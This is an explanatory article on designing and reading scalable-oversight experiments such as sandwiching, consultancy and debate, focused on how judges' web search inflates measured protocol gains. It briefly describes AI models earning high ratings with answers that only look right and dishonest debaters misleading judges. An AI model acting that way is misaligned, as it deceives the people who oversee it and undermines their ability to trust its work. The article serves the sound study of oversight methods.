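# Web search by human judges in scalable oversight experiments: designing and reading studies that lookup can confound

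## What an oversight experiment tests, and how web search enters the result

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not reliably check unaided. These methods are needed because of how developers train such systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once the model can draw on knowledge the raters lack, they may reward answers that only look right, and training will then produce more of those answers.

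Most of the proposed remedies give the human supervisor some AI help in judging AI work, and researchers test these remedies on people. In a typical experiment, a non-expert, called the judge, gets a hard question with two or four possible answers, hears an AI system argue or advise, and chooses an answer. Cheaper versions use a weaker AI model as the judge. The procedure by which the judge gets help or arguments from AI is called the protocol, and researchers usually measure a protocol by the share of questions its judges get right.

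Web search complicates this measure. A judge with a browser may choose correctly because she weighed the AI's argument well, or because she found the answer on a web page without needing the argument. Only the first case is evidence that she can supervise an AI. Researchers therefore have to decide whether judges may search, and readers have to work out how searching affected the score.

### Sandwiching

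Many of these experiments derive from a proposal by Cotra (2021) in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She suggests picking a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then looking for a way for the less capable group to reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. This is called "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. In one of her examples, experts in economics or physics first train a model to answer long questions in their field. People who know very little about the field then try to match that performance by some process of their own.

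Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this into an experimental design with three roles. The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but lack some knowledge or skill needed to do it alone. The model has most of that knowledge but does not reliably use it. The experts can do the task, but they come in only at the end, to evaluate how well the non-experts did. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures an oversight method by the gap between what a model does under non-expert supervision and under expert supervision. In practice, an answer key often replaces the experts. It did so in the first trial by Bowman and colleagues, where people who chatted with a model scored higher than both the model and their own unaided attempts.

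The design fails if the non-experts gain access to the experts' knowledge too early. Bowman and colleagues therefore bar them from any help or input from the experts, "including preexisting written materials". In their example, taken from Cotra, people with no clinical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without involving a clinician or consulting the medical literature. Read literally, the rule excludes much of the web, since hospital advice pages and professors' lecture notes are preexisting written materials from experts.

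Elsewhere, though, the founding texts allow outside help. Bowman and colleagues write that sandwiching places no limit on how participants interact with the model and, potentially, with "additional outside resources". Cotra lets her translators, who barely know one of their two languages, use a dictionary, and she expects that the help will include models that fetch and summarise relevant papers. She argues that a technique that works in a sandwich should keep working when models overtake the best humans, provided that researchers have not built the better group's expertise into the tools they gave the weaker group.

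A dictionary is expert writing, but the passages are consistent if the rule applies only to experts' answers to the task at hand. A dictionary gives the meanings of words, and the translator still has to translate. This seems the sensible reading, but neither text states it, and pages on the open web often contain both experts' answers to the task and other expert writing.

### Consultancy and debate

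*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares three common protocols. In consultancy, one AI argues to the judge for one answer, and the judge may question it. The experimenter assigns the answer, often at random, so that the consultant argues for the wrong one half of the time and a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

In open consultancy, the AI consultant argues for the answer it prefers, so a judge who always believes it does better. If the consultant is right on three questions out of four, that judge scores 75%.

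*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the debate protocol. Two AIs (or, in some trials, two people) argue for opposing answers, each can attack the other's arguments, and the judge picks a winner. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Studies of all three protocols often add a baseline in which the judge answers without AI help.

### The gap between judge and model

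If the judge could answer the question on her own, her correct verdict would be no evidence that she can supervise a system more capable than she is. Experimenters therefore need the judge to be at a disadvantage, and with current models and ordinary questions they often have to create that disadvantage. For trials with human debaters, Irving and colleagues suggested domains where the experts have much more time than the judge, a large store of external information, or expertise that the judge lacks.

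One common way to create a gap between debaters and judge is to hide a text from the judge. In some of the tasks that Kenton and colleagues ran, with AI models as judges, the debaters could read an article and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. In other tasks, the gap came only from pairing a strong debater with weaker judges. Judges did better with debate than with no help when the article was hidden, but results on the other tasks were mixed. The kind of gap can therefore change what an experiment finds.

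Another method is to pick subjects that few people know. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote two-option questions on topics such as mirror life and exascale computing. Before any debate, their human judges got about 48% right, which is close to chance. After reading a debate, judges in the main debate condition improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy. Because the experimenters had asked for each judge's opinion beforehand, they could separate the debate's effect from the judges' prior beliefs.

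Web access closes the judge's gap in external information at once and supplies a fair part of the missing expertise too. The questions tend to be searchable because the experimenter needs a correct answer to score against, and correct answers usually come from published sources. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from reliable pages such as NASA's. One of their questions is whether the Joint European Torus, a fusion machine in England, set a record with 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy or never generated any plasma. Anyone could find the answer in under a minute by searching for the machine's name. Carro and colleagues therefore told participants not to consult the internet, chatbots, books or any other outside source.

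In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) staged debates about short detective stories, partly because each story contains a fixed set of evidence and the debaters don't need to retrieve more.

### Six routes to a correct verdict

In an invented example, a judge is asked which antibiotic is more likely to cause dangerous bleeding in a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin, cefalexin or co-trimoxazole. The answer is co-trimoxazole, which slows a liver enzyme that clears warfarin from the body, so warfarin builds up. The protocol is open consultancy, the consultant argues for co-trimoxazole, and the experimenter has told the judge that the consultant is usually but not always right.

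The judge may evaluate the argument, which is the skill the experiment is meant to measure. She asks why co-trimoxazole raises the risk and hears about the enzyme. She asks whether cefalexin acts on the same enzyme, then starts a fresh conversation and asks the question the other way round to check for contradictions. She finds none, and the explanation accounts for the difference between the two drugs, so she chooses co-trimoxazole.

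She may instead use claim checking, which means testing particular statements in the argument against outside sources. The consultant has named the enzyme, CYP2C9, so she searches for a list of drugs that inhibit it and finds one of the two ingredients of co-trimoxazole there. That settles one premise, but to reach a verdict she still has to decide whether slower clearance is enough to cause bleeding, and whether cefalexin might do harm in some other way.

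Looking up the answer is quicker. She types the whole question into a search engine, reads on a hospital's page that co-trimoxazole can cause serious bleeding in people on warfarin, and enters that as her answer. She could do this without reading the consultant's argument.

The three remaining ways to reach the correct answer don't require a browser. She may have prior knowledge, perhaps because her father took warfarin and a pharmacist once warned him not to take this drug. She may defer to the consultant because she remembers that the consultant is usually right. Or she may guess at random, in which case she will be right half the time.

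All of these appear on the score sheet as the same correct answer. Having the consultant argue for cefalexin would remove only one of them. A judge who defers to the consultant would then be wrong, but the pharmacist's warning or the hospital's page could still lead a judge to the right answer.

The routes also overlap. The page that confirms the claim about the enzyme may well warn, in its next line, against combining the drug with warfarin. The judge would then have found the answer while trying only to check a claim, and no rule about her intentions could have prevented it.

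Real judges reach correct answers by different routes, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *Confirmation bias* when they read through their transcripts. In their first study, 192 people each discussed four two-option questions with a language model. The researchers had recorded the model's direct answers beforehand, and for each participant exactly one of the four was wrong. In 72 cases the participant got that question right anyway, which would be scored as catching the model's error. In 40 of these, the participant more or less did catch it, by drawing contradictions out of the model or by piecing the answer together after probing in several ways. In another 20, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. Of the remaining 12 participants, six had learned nothing useful, four seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one already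 knew the answer, and one broke the rules and asked an outside source. So even in a study that did not allow outside sources, only a little over half of the apparent catches came from evaluation. This sorting depends on the researchers' reading of conversations and notes, but the scores alone would not have shown the difference.

Routes can combine as well, and a combination can look much more impressive than its parts. Recchia and colleagues suspect this of the first sandwiching trial. When they reanalysed its data on exam questions, participants with access to the model were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one turn with it. That would make sense if many people answered what they knew and deferred on the rest. (Long conversations may also just mark hard questions, so the pattern is only suggestive.)

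Suppose a judge knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-option questions and guesses at the other 60, so she scores 70 alone. Suppose the model also scores 70, and is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. If she answers the questions she knows and accepts the model's answers on the rest, she scores 40 plus 70% of 60, which is 82. That is 12 points more than either scores alone, even though she hasn't assessed any arguments.

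Now suppose a judge knows none of the answers but can find 40 of them with a browser. She also scores 82, compared with the 70 she would get by pure deference. The extra 12 points come from the search engine. If the experimenter credits them to the protocol, they are lookup contamination, which is the part of a measured result that comes from lookup but is wrongly attributed to the protocol.

### The dispute over search

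The argument for keeping judges off the web is that oversight is hardest when a model has gone beyond what any expert knows, and then there is no page to find. A judge who succeeds in an experiment by finding the experts' answer has relied on something that will be missing in the real situation the experiment stands in for. Bowman and colleagues want techniques that give supervisors enough justified confidence to do without experts altogether, and a technique that relies on experts' published work does not meet that goal. On this view, lookup replaces the skill the experiment is meant to test, and a high score is most misleading in the cases people care about most.

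Others reply that consulting sources is part of competent oversight, and that a supervisor who may not look anything up is unrealistic. The NYU Alignment Research Group, in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, described two pilots in which people who could not program had to pick the correct output of a short Python function with the help of AI debaters or a consultant. The judges had a search box because, without outside information, a dishonest debater should be able to invent its own rules for Python and apply them consistently, and a judge who had never seen Python would be unable to find out. The researchers hoped to see debates depend on narrow, well-aimed searches, but the judges hardly searched. A reader of the postmortem suggested that they could have asked both AIs what to look up. Recchia and colleagues came to a similar view about outside sources. They listed the lack of them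 among the limitations of their first study, and in their second they had participants spend about 20 minutes researching each question online.

Supporters of this second case need not count a looked-up answer as a success for the protocol. They want judges to check claims, and their opponents mainly fear that judges will look up answers, so much of the disagreement is about whether an experimenter can allow checking without lookup. That looks feasible with the Python questions. A web page can tell the judge what an operator does, and so expose a debater who has lied about it, but it is unlikely to give the output of that particular function for that particular input. With the warfarin question it is close to hopeless, because almost any page that would help the judge check the argument also gives the answer.

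## Deciding what the judges' accuracy should show

An experimenter who is unsure whether to let judges search should first decide what she wants their accuracy to show. She may want to know whether the protocol helps judges who have no search engine, or whether it helps judges who have one. If it helps judges who can search, she may also want to know whether they are evaluating the AI's arguments better or only searching better.

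Which of these matters depends on what the result is for. Anyone who hopes to use debate on problems that no expert has solved mostly cares about judges without search. A company whose raters already have browsers wants to know whether adding debate makes their ratings more accurate, and may not mind how. But if the company cites its result as evidence that debate will keep working on harder problems, it has to show that the raters became better at evaluation, because better searching won't help when the answer isn't on the web.

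### How lookup distorts a gain

A toy model makes the difference easier to see. (It is an invented illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data.) Suppose judges settle a share *q* of the questions by looking up the correct answer, and get a share *v* of the remaining questions right by other means. Then

accuracy = *q* + (1 − *q*)*v*

Here *v* is only a rough measure of evaluation, because it also reflects prior knowledge, deference and lucky guesses. On two-option questions, guessing alone gives a *v* of 0.5.

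Suppose judges find the correct answer by searching on 40% of questions (*q* = 0.4) and are right on 60% of the rest (*v* = 0.6). Their overall accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. If a protocol raises *v* to 0.7, overall accuracy rises to 0.82. The experimenter sees a gain of only 6 points, although accuracy on the questions the judges had to judge for themselves rose by 10, because the protocol could not improve accuracy on the 40% they had already looked up.

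Accuracy can also rise when evaluation hasn't changed. Suppose the protocol only helps judges by suggesting better search terms. For example, a debater might mention the name of an enzyme, and typing it into a search engine brings up the right page. If *q* rises from 0.4 to 0.5 while *v* stays at 0.6, accuracy rises from 0.76 to 0.80. In an experiment of ordinary size, it would be hard to tell this 4-point gain from the 6-point gain of a protocol that improves evaluation.

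A single accuracy figure cannot determine two unknowns. Judges could score 0.80 by looking up half the answers and getting 60% of the rest right, or by looking up nothing and getting 80% right. An experimenter who knew *q* could calculate *v* as (accuracy − *q*)/(1 − *q*), but finding *q* requires some record of what the judges looked up.

In the model, *v* describes only the questions left over after lookup. These are probably harder than average, since well-documented facts tend to be better known too. Suppose judges without search get 60% right overall, with 80% on the questions they could have looked up and about 47% on the others. Giving them search then raises their accuracy to 68%, not 76%, because it mostly settles questions they would have got right anyway. Anyone who calculates *v* for the searching judges will get 0.47 and may wrongly conclude that search has made them worse at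 evaluation.

So far, search has only ever helped. Real pages can be wrong or out of date, and judges can misread good ones. Recchia and colleagues even found that people who researched a model's answer online became more confident in it when it was wrong. To allow for this, let *m* be the share of questions on which a judge finds a wrong answer and accepts it:

accuracy = *q* + (1 − *q* − *m*)*v*

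If *m* is 0.1, the judges in the first example score 0.70 instead of 0.76. The protocol that raises *v* to 0.7 brings them to 0.75, so its 10-point improvement in *v* now appears as a 5-point improvement in accuracy.

So whether search helps depends on how accurate the judges are without it. Search corrects a share *q*(1 − *v*) of all answers, which the judges would otherwise have got wrong, and spoils a share *mv*, which they would have got right. With *q* at 0.4 and *m* at 0.1, search raises a judge's accuracy from a *v* of 0.6 to 0.70, but lowers it from a *v* of 0.9 to 0.85. A protocol could also raise accuracy by making judges more suspicious of bad pages, which would lower *m*. Cutting *m* from 0.1 to zero would add 6 points in the first example with *v* unchanged. It is debatable whether that counts as better evaluation, since the judge is assessing a web page rather than the AI's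 argument.

### Four groups of judges

The cleanest way to separate these effects is to assign judges at random to four groups. Half of the judges get the protocol, and some in each half are allowed to search. The search-only group sees nothing from the AI under test, and the group with neither the protocol nor search sees only the question.

To learn whether the protocol helps judges without search, the experimenter compares the two groups that may not search. To learn whether it helps judges who can search, she compares judges who have both search and the protocol with the search-only group. Comparing judges who have both with judges who have neither does not isolate the protocol's effect. In the first example, those two groups score 0.82 and 0.60, a difference of 22 points, but the search-only group gains 16 of those points without the protocol. Crediting those 16 points to the protocol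 would be lookup contamination.

She needs all four groups to learn whether the protocol improves evaluation or only searching, because she has to compare its gain with search to its gain without search. The difference between these gains, called the interaction, is (0.82 − 0.76) − (0.70 − 0.60) = −0.04 in the first example. The table shows invented results for three protocols, each starting from a *q* of 0.4 and a *v* of 0.6.

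| What the protocol does | Neither | Protocol only | Search only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises *v* to 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 | −0.04 |
| Raises *q* to 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.80 | +0.04 |
| Raises both | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 | −0.01 |

In the first row, the interaction is negative even though search and the protocol don't interfere with each other. The protocol improves evaluation by the same amount in both settings, but lookup leaves fewer questions on which the improvement can show. (Under the model, the interaction equals −*q* times the rise in *v*, which is −0.4 × 0.1.) The protocol that only improves searching is easy to recognise, because it doesn't improve the accuracy of judges who can't search. The last row is the easiest to misread. The protocol improves both evaluation and searching, but the two effects on the interaction nearly cancel,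 so an experimenter might see an interaction close to zero and conclude that search made no difference to how the protocol worked.

The "protocol only" column is therefore the best evidence of better evaluation, but it comes from judges without a browser. Judges with a browser may read the arguments less carefully because they can look things up, and the four totals alone won't show whether they do.

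Interactions also take large samples to detect. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 350 independent judgments per group for the first protocol's 10-point gain without search, about 720 for its 6-point gain with search, and about 3,800 for the interaction of −0.04. Most studies with human judges are far smaller than that, so a finding of "no significant interaction" will usually be very weak evidence that there is no interaction.

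Perhaps for this reason, full four-group studies are hard to find. Recchia and colleagues added a search-only group to their second study, but it had only ten people. A fact-checking experiment comes close. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to decide whether claims were true or false, with 16 people in each of five conditions and 20 claims per person. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool their readers. People with no help got 59% right. Those who saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia got 73%, and those who instead saw an explanation by ChatGPT got 74%. If the two gains had added up, people who saw both would have scored 88%. They did no better than people who saw only the paragraphs, which puts the interaction at around −0.15.

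That is much worse than the toy model predicts. To lift accuracy from 59% to 73%, the paragraphs must have settled about a third of the claims, and with *q* at 0.34 and *v* at 0.74, people who saw both the paragraphs and the explanations should have scored about 83%. They probably fell short because Si and colleagues had ChatGPT write its explanations from the same ten paragraphs. The explanation group was already getting search results secondhand, so adding the paragraphs told them little that was new. The same could happen in any oversight experiment where the AI can search and the judges can't. If the debaters quote web pages, judges without a browser still see search results and can't serve as a group without search.

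The study also shows why *q* has to count only the answers judges find and use, not all the answers within their reach. The ten paragraphs contained all the evidence needed to decide 81.5% of the claims. People would have scored at least 81.5% if they had used that evidence every time, but they scored 73%.

### The deference benchmark

A judge can also score well by agreeing with the model, without searching or evaluating anything. If she always agrees, her score equals the model's accuracy. This score is the deference benchmark, and it applies wherever judges know or can guess the model's answer, as in open consultancy. If the model is right on 75% of the questions and a protocol raises judges' accuracy from 55% to 74%, the judges have clearly learned something, but the experimenter could have got higher accuracy by using the model's answers without the judges.

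The benchmark is hard to beat when the model is usually right, because each correct answer a judge rejects cancels out an error she catches, and there are many more correct answers than errors. When the model is right 75% of the time, there are three correct answers for every wrong one, so a judge who rejects 10% of the correct answers must catch more than 30% of the errors to beat the benchmark. When the model is right 95% of the time, a judge who rejects just 5% of the correct answers must catch 95% of the errors to match it.

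Recchia and colleagues built their first study around this comparison. Their participants' final accuracy was 71%, significantly below the model's 75%. The 72 errors they apparently caught were 37.5% of the cases in which the model was wrong. The overall score implies that they were right in about 82% of the cases in which the model was right. Because they rejected about 18% of its correct answers, they would have had to catch 54% of its errors to match its accuracy. People in the study by Si and colleagues did not beat the model either. ChatGPT's explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims, and the people who read them scored 74%.

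Researchers should report judges' accuracy separately for the questions the model gets right and the questions it gets wrong, because an overall score can hide deference to the model. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. In the consultancy sessions, where the consultant argued for a randomly assigned side, overall accuracy barely changed, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. But pooling the subgroups by whether the consultant was right shows that judgments shifted a great deal, mostly toward the consultant's side. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the falsehood.

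Splitting the results by whether the model was right can also reveal a benefit that doesn't show in the total. Half of the participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Their overall gain was no bigger than the other half's, but they were more often right where the model was wrong. Kenton and colleagues found something similar with AI judges when they compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and an opponent argues for the other. On questions without a hidden text, their strongest judge was about equally accurate under the two protocols. But judges did much better with debate when the AI had chosen the wrong answer, and a little worse when it had chosen the right one. This may well be a good trade for supervision, since the purpose of a supervisor is to notice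 when the model is wrong.

The kind of help people get also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI output. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its own explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Si and colleagues' results are similar. On claims where ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who read it got 35% right, compared with 54% for people who read the paragraphs.

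When results are split in this way, judges who saw the model's explanations should be compared with unaided judges on the same questions, because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be harder for people too. In Si and colleagues' study, people with no help scored 61% on the claims ChatGPT got right and 49% on the claims it got wrong. People scored 87% with a correct explanation and 35% with a wrong one. The wrong explanations therefore lowered accuracy from 49% to 35%. Measuring the drop from 87% would overstate their effect.

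A judge who is right where the model is wrong has not deferred to it, but she may have looked up the answer. If she finds 40% of the answers online, whether or not the model is right, and defers on the rest, an experimenter without a search-only group might report that she catches 40% of the model's errors.

When the consultant's answer is assigned at random, judges can't improve their accuracy by deferring to it, but they still can by looking the answer up. Random assignment also makes half of the consultant's answers wrong, whereas a model that is right 75% of the time gives judges an error to catch in only a quarter of cases. But Recchia and colleagues point out that real supervisors will often know a generally reliable model's own answer, and an experiment with randomly assigned answers can't show how much that knowledge sways them.

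### Measuring judges before and after

Four groups are expensive to run, so some researchers compare each judge with herself instead. She answers the question, goes through the protocol and answers again. Rahman and colleagues did this, and Carro and colleagues followed them. The design handles prior knowledge well, because a judge who already knew the answer will usually be right both times and add nothing to the gain.

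Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments, one per person, across five experiments with debate, consultancy and group discussion. Their main result comes from 92 people who answered a question, read a debate and then answered the question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 19 people switching from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switching the other way, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 people who heard a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%.

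A starting point of 41.3% is below chance, which raises a suspicion. If the debate had merely unsettled people, so that they forgot their first answer and tossed a coin, they would have risen to about 50% without learning anything. The breakdown by prior belief counts against this. Carro and colleagues had also asked each person about the general topic, for instance whether anyone had ever built a supersonic aircraft. People with the wrong general belief went from 20% to 44% on the specific question, as coin-tossing would roughly predict. But people with the right general belief went from 62% to 70%, and coin-tossing would have pulled them down towards 50%. (Neither change is significant by itself after correction, so this is suggestive at best.)

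Lookup is harder to rule out. The first answer controls for what a judge already knew, but not for anything she looked up before the second. A judge who answers wrongly, reads the debate, searches the web and then answers correctly counts as one of the 19. If five of them did that, and would otherwise have stayed wrong, the debate itself contributed 11 points rather than 16.

Carro and colleagues banned outside sources for the whole study, including this interval. They also gave an attention check, reviewed every submission by hand and excluded people who finished too quickly, but none of these checks is aimed at lookup. A person who searches can pass an attention check, and since searching takes time, she is less likely than others to finish too quickly. Carro and colleagues don't report recording screens or browsing, or asking participants at the end whether they had looked anything up.

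Their results offer some indirect reassurance. First answers to these easily searched questions were close to chance, so hardly anyone can have been searching at that stage. Accuracy also didn't rise among the people who heard a consultant, though they had the same opportunity to cheat. A judge who had just read the answer on NASA's website would presumably be close to certain of it. When Carro and colleagues pooled everyone who had read a debate about the question they then answered, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right only 75% of the time. If many of them had looked up the answer, they should have been right more often.

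The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it seems, though, because a debate gives people better reasons to search and better search terms. In the debate about American policy on supersonic flight, one debater says that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, and the other denies that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner. A reader who wonders which of them is lying can search for Concorde. In consultancy, only a consultant arguing for the truth would have reason to mention Concorde, so people who heard the false side may never have seen the name. This is the case from the toy model in which a protocol raises *q* and leaves *v* unchanged. Lookup probably doesn't account for most of the gain, but the design can't rule out that it accounts for some.

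One modest addition would be a control group under the same ban on outside sources. Its members would answer the question, spend as long reading the two debaters' main factual claims, without the arguments, as the judges spend on the debate, and then answer again. They would have the same search terms as the judges and the same opportunity to break the ban by using them. Any rise in their accuracy would come from lookup or from the claims alone, and the experimenter could subtract it from the judges' rise before crediting the rest to debate.

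## Choosing which sources judges may use

The simplest rule an experimenter can give judges is a ban on outside sources. Alternatively, she can give them a fixed text, make them use a single search tool that records their searches, allow the whole web except generative AI, have an AI pick search results for them, or let them use any source they like. Each rule blocks only some of the ways a judge could reach a correct verdict.

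| Rule | What it isolates | What it leaves uncontrolled | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside sources | What judges can do with the AI's help and their own knowledge | Prior knowledge, deference, guessing, secret searches | Bowman and colleagues, for people working alone; Recchia and colleagues, first study; Carro and colleagues |
| A supplied text only | Evaluation and claim checking against evidence the experimenter knows | Lookup within the text, differences in reading speed | Bowman and colleagues, for questions about stories; Si and colleagues |
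| One logged search box | Which searches judges ran, so that the experimenter can later tell lookup from claim checking | Lookup itself, searches on another device | NYU Alignment Research Group, in its Python pilots |
| Open web without generative AI | Whether a protocol helps people who have an ordinary search engine | Lookup, wrong pages, AI answers on search pages | Recchia and colleagues, second study |
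| AI-selected search results | How judges weigh evidence they did not have to find | Lookup if the results contain the answer, slant in the selection | Jain and colleagues |
| No restriction | How well judges do with every tool they would have at work | All of the above, plus help from other AI systems | No clear example |

The choice of sources matters a lot for the warfarin question. Suppose the judge wants to check the consultant's claim that co-trimoxazole slows the enzyme CYP2C9. With no outside sources, she can only question the consultant again. If the experimenter gives her a list of drugs that slow the enzyme, with any warnings about warfarin removed, she can check the claim but still has to reach the verdict herself. If she checks it on the open web, she will probably find a page that gives the answer. If an AI selects her search results, whether she sees the answer depends on whether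 it picks the list or the hospital's page. With no restriction, she can ask another chatbot the question, and her score may then mostly reflect how good that chatbot is.

Giving judges a text is therefore the surest way to let them check claims without lookup on a question like this one. But someone has to prepare the text and guess in advance which claims judges will want to check.

An experimenter interested in judges without search needs one of the first two rules. An experimenter interested in raters with browsers needs a rule close to those raters' working conditions, and needs to apply it to the search-only group too.

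### A closed-book experiment

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching trial, which is the best-known study to keep judges from using outside sources. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten judges, five for each of two tasks, and paid them at least $20 an hour. The judges were assisted by a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful in conversation.

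The first task used MMLU, whose four-option questions come largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. One question describes a clause in a land deed and asks what kind of covenant it is. The second task used QuALITY, which has four-option questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Each story usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant passages.

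Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The table gives the average scores.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Human experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best method without people, the model reasoned through each question 20 times, and a second model picked the reasoning it rated highest. On MMLU, the first model was also given five solved examples. People chatting with the model scored about 10 points higher than this method on both tasks.

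Current models do far better on such questions, so their ability would no longer fall between that of these participants and that of the experts, as sandwiching requires. The design is still worth studying because later experimenters have copied it and its weak points are unusually well documented.

Bowman and colleagues state a ban on web search only for people working alone, who could use neither the model nor "any other outside resources (including web search)". The instructions they print for people working with the model on QuALITY contain no such ban. The MMLU participants got what Bowman and colleagues call a slight variant of these instructions, which they do not print.

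The gap hardly matters for QuALITY, because five minutes leave little time to both question the assistant and search the web. The MMLU task had no time limit, and Bowman and colleagues note that such questions are fairly common on the web. If people with the assistant could search and people without it could not, some of the 18-point gain on MMLU would come from lookup rather than from the assistant.

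This probably didn't happen on a large scale. Bowman and colleagues attribute some of the participants' mistakes to their limited ability to check the model's facts, an explanation that would make little sense if they had been using a search engine. Recchia and colleagues, who adapted the guidance for their first study, explicitly told participants "Please don't use Google or any other outside service" to double-check the assistant. They may have taken this ban from the unprinted variant or added it themselves.

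The participants' notes give some idea of what judges do when they can't consult other sources. On MMLU, they asked the assistant about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between so that an earlier mistake would not carry over. They came to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. This approach is sensible, but it fails when the model is consistently wrong. The group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

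On QuALITY, participants had the story in front of them, so they could do more than test the assistant's answers for consistency. They asked the assistant for a quotation and checked whether it was in the text, or searched the story for an unusual term from its answer, such as "radium gun". This is claim checking, and the experimenter knows exactly what evidence the judge could have found. A supplied text can still allow lookup if the judge has time to read it all, which the time limit was meant to prevent.

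Judges saw the correct answer after giving each of their own, so they could learn when to trust the assistant. This made their work unrealistically easy in one way, because someone supervising a model that knows more than any expert gets no such feedback. The effect was probably small, since accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% from the first half of the work to the second.

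### The excluded participants

Bowman and colleagues recruited five people per task but report results for only four. Working alone on MMLU, one participant scored 84% while the other four averaged 57%. On QuALITY, one scored 89% and the others averaged 49%. They dropped these two high scorers because both had also beaten the model's best result, and sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model when working alone.

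They admit they could not fully rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two, they thought it more likely that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. The exclusion is defensible either way.

Excluding the two high scorers creates a selection effect. Had they stayed in, the average for people alone would have been about 63% on MMLU (5 points higher) and 57% on QuALITY (8 points higher). The published results omit them, so readers can't tell how much the assistant helped them or whether it made them worse. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing such people makes it harder to see cases where the assistance does not help at all. Any very high score is also partly luck, so removing only the high scorers biases the baseline downward, because participants who had bad luck remain.

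A screening test would avoid most of this. The experimenter could give every applicant a separate set of questions, admit those who meet a cut-off she fixed in advance, and then keep everyone she admitted.

Like the exclusion, screening would do less about cheating. Someone who looks up nearly everything stands out, but someone who looks up ten answers out of 100 that she would otherwise have guessed gains only seven or eight points and looks like a slightly better participant. The assistant will seem less useful than it is if she does this while working alone, and more useful if she does it while working with the assistant.

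### What a search ban leaves in

Even if every participant obeyed the ban, the whole gain on MMLU could have come from participants answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Suppose each person either knows the answer or guesses among four options. Someone who scores 57.2% alone then knows about 43% of the answers and guesses on the other 57%, getting a quarter of those right. The model is right 57.2% of the time when asked directly, so if she accepts its answer whenever she doesn't know her own, she scores 43% plus 57.2% of the remaining 57%, or 75.6%. The actual participants scored 75.4% with the model.

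The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate on the questions people know and the ones they don't, but it is probably less accurate on the latter. People who let the model explain itself probably also got better answers than they would have from its choice of a letter alone. These errors have opposite effects, and nobody knows how large they are. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72.0%, nearly 5 points below the actual 76.8%, so people there seem to have done more than combine what they knew with what the model told them.

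Recchia and colleagues obtained the conversation transcripts and counted participants' messages, and the results support the same conclusion. On MMLU, people who ended with the correct answer had sent 4.52 messages on average, compared with 5.60 for those who ended with a wrong one (p = .013). Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of being right. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages, as one would expect if they skipped the assistant on questions they could already answer.

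Bowman and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a stronger model and found a larger difference, with 3.61 messages before correct answers and 5.80 before wrong ones. On QuALITY there was no difference in the original experiment, with 4.53 against 4.54 messages, and no significant difference in the repeat. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the task, since nobody comes to an unfamiliar story already knowing the answers, so people can answer little on their own before they defer.

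This evidence is only suggestive, since hard questions tend to lead to both longer conversations and wrong answers. The QuALITY result is inconclusive because the five-minute limit may have stopped people from talking longer about harder questions.

Two other details call for caution. Someone who simply defers needs to send only one message, yet even when people got MMLU questions right, they sent between four and five. Many of them must have done some questioning, although they may have deferred in the end. The significance tests also treat 399 conversations as independent, although they come from four people answering the same 100 questions. A single very hard question can therefore contribute four long conversations with wrong answers.

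The same data would allow a better test. All four people answered every question, so one could compare conversations about the same question and check whether the person who talked longest was still the most likely to be wrong. That would control for the question's overall difficulty, though a question can still be harder for one person than for another.

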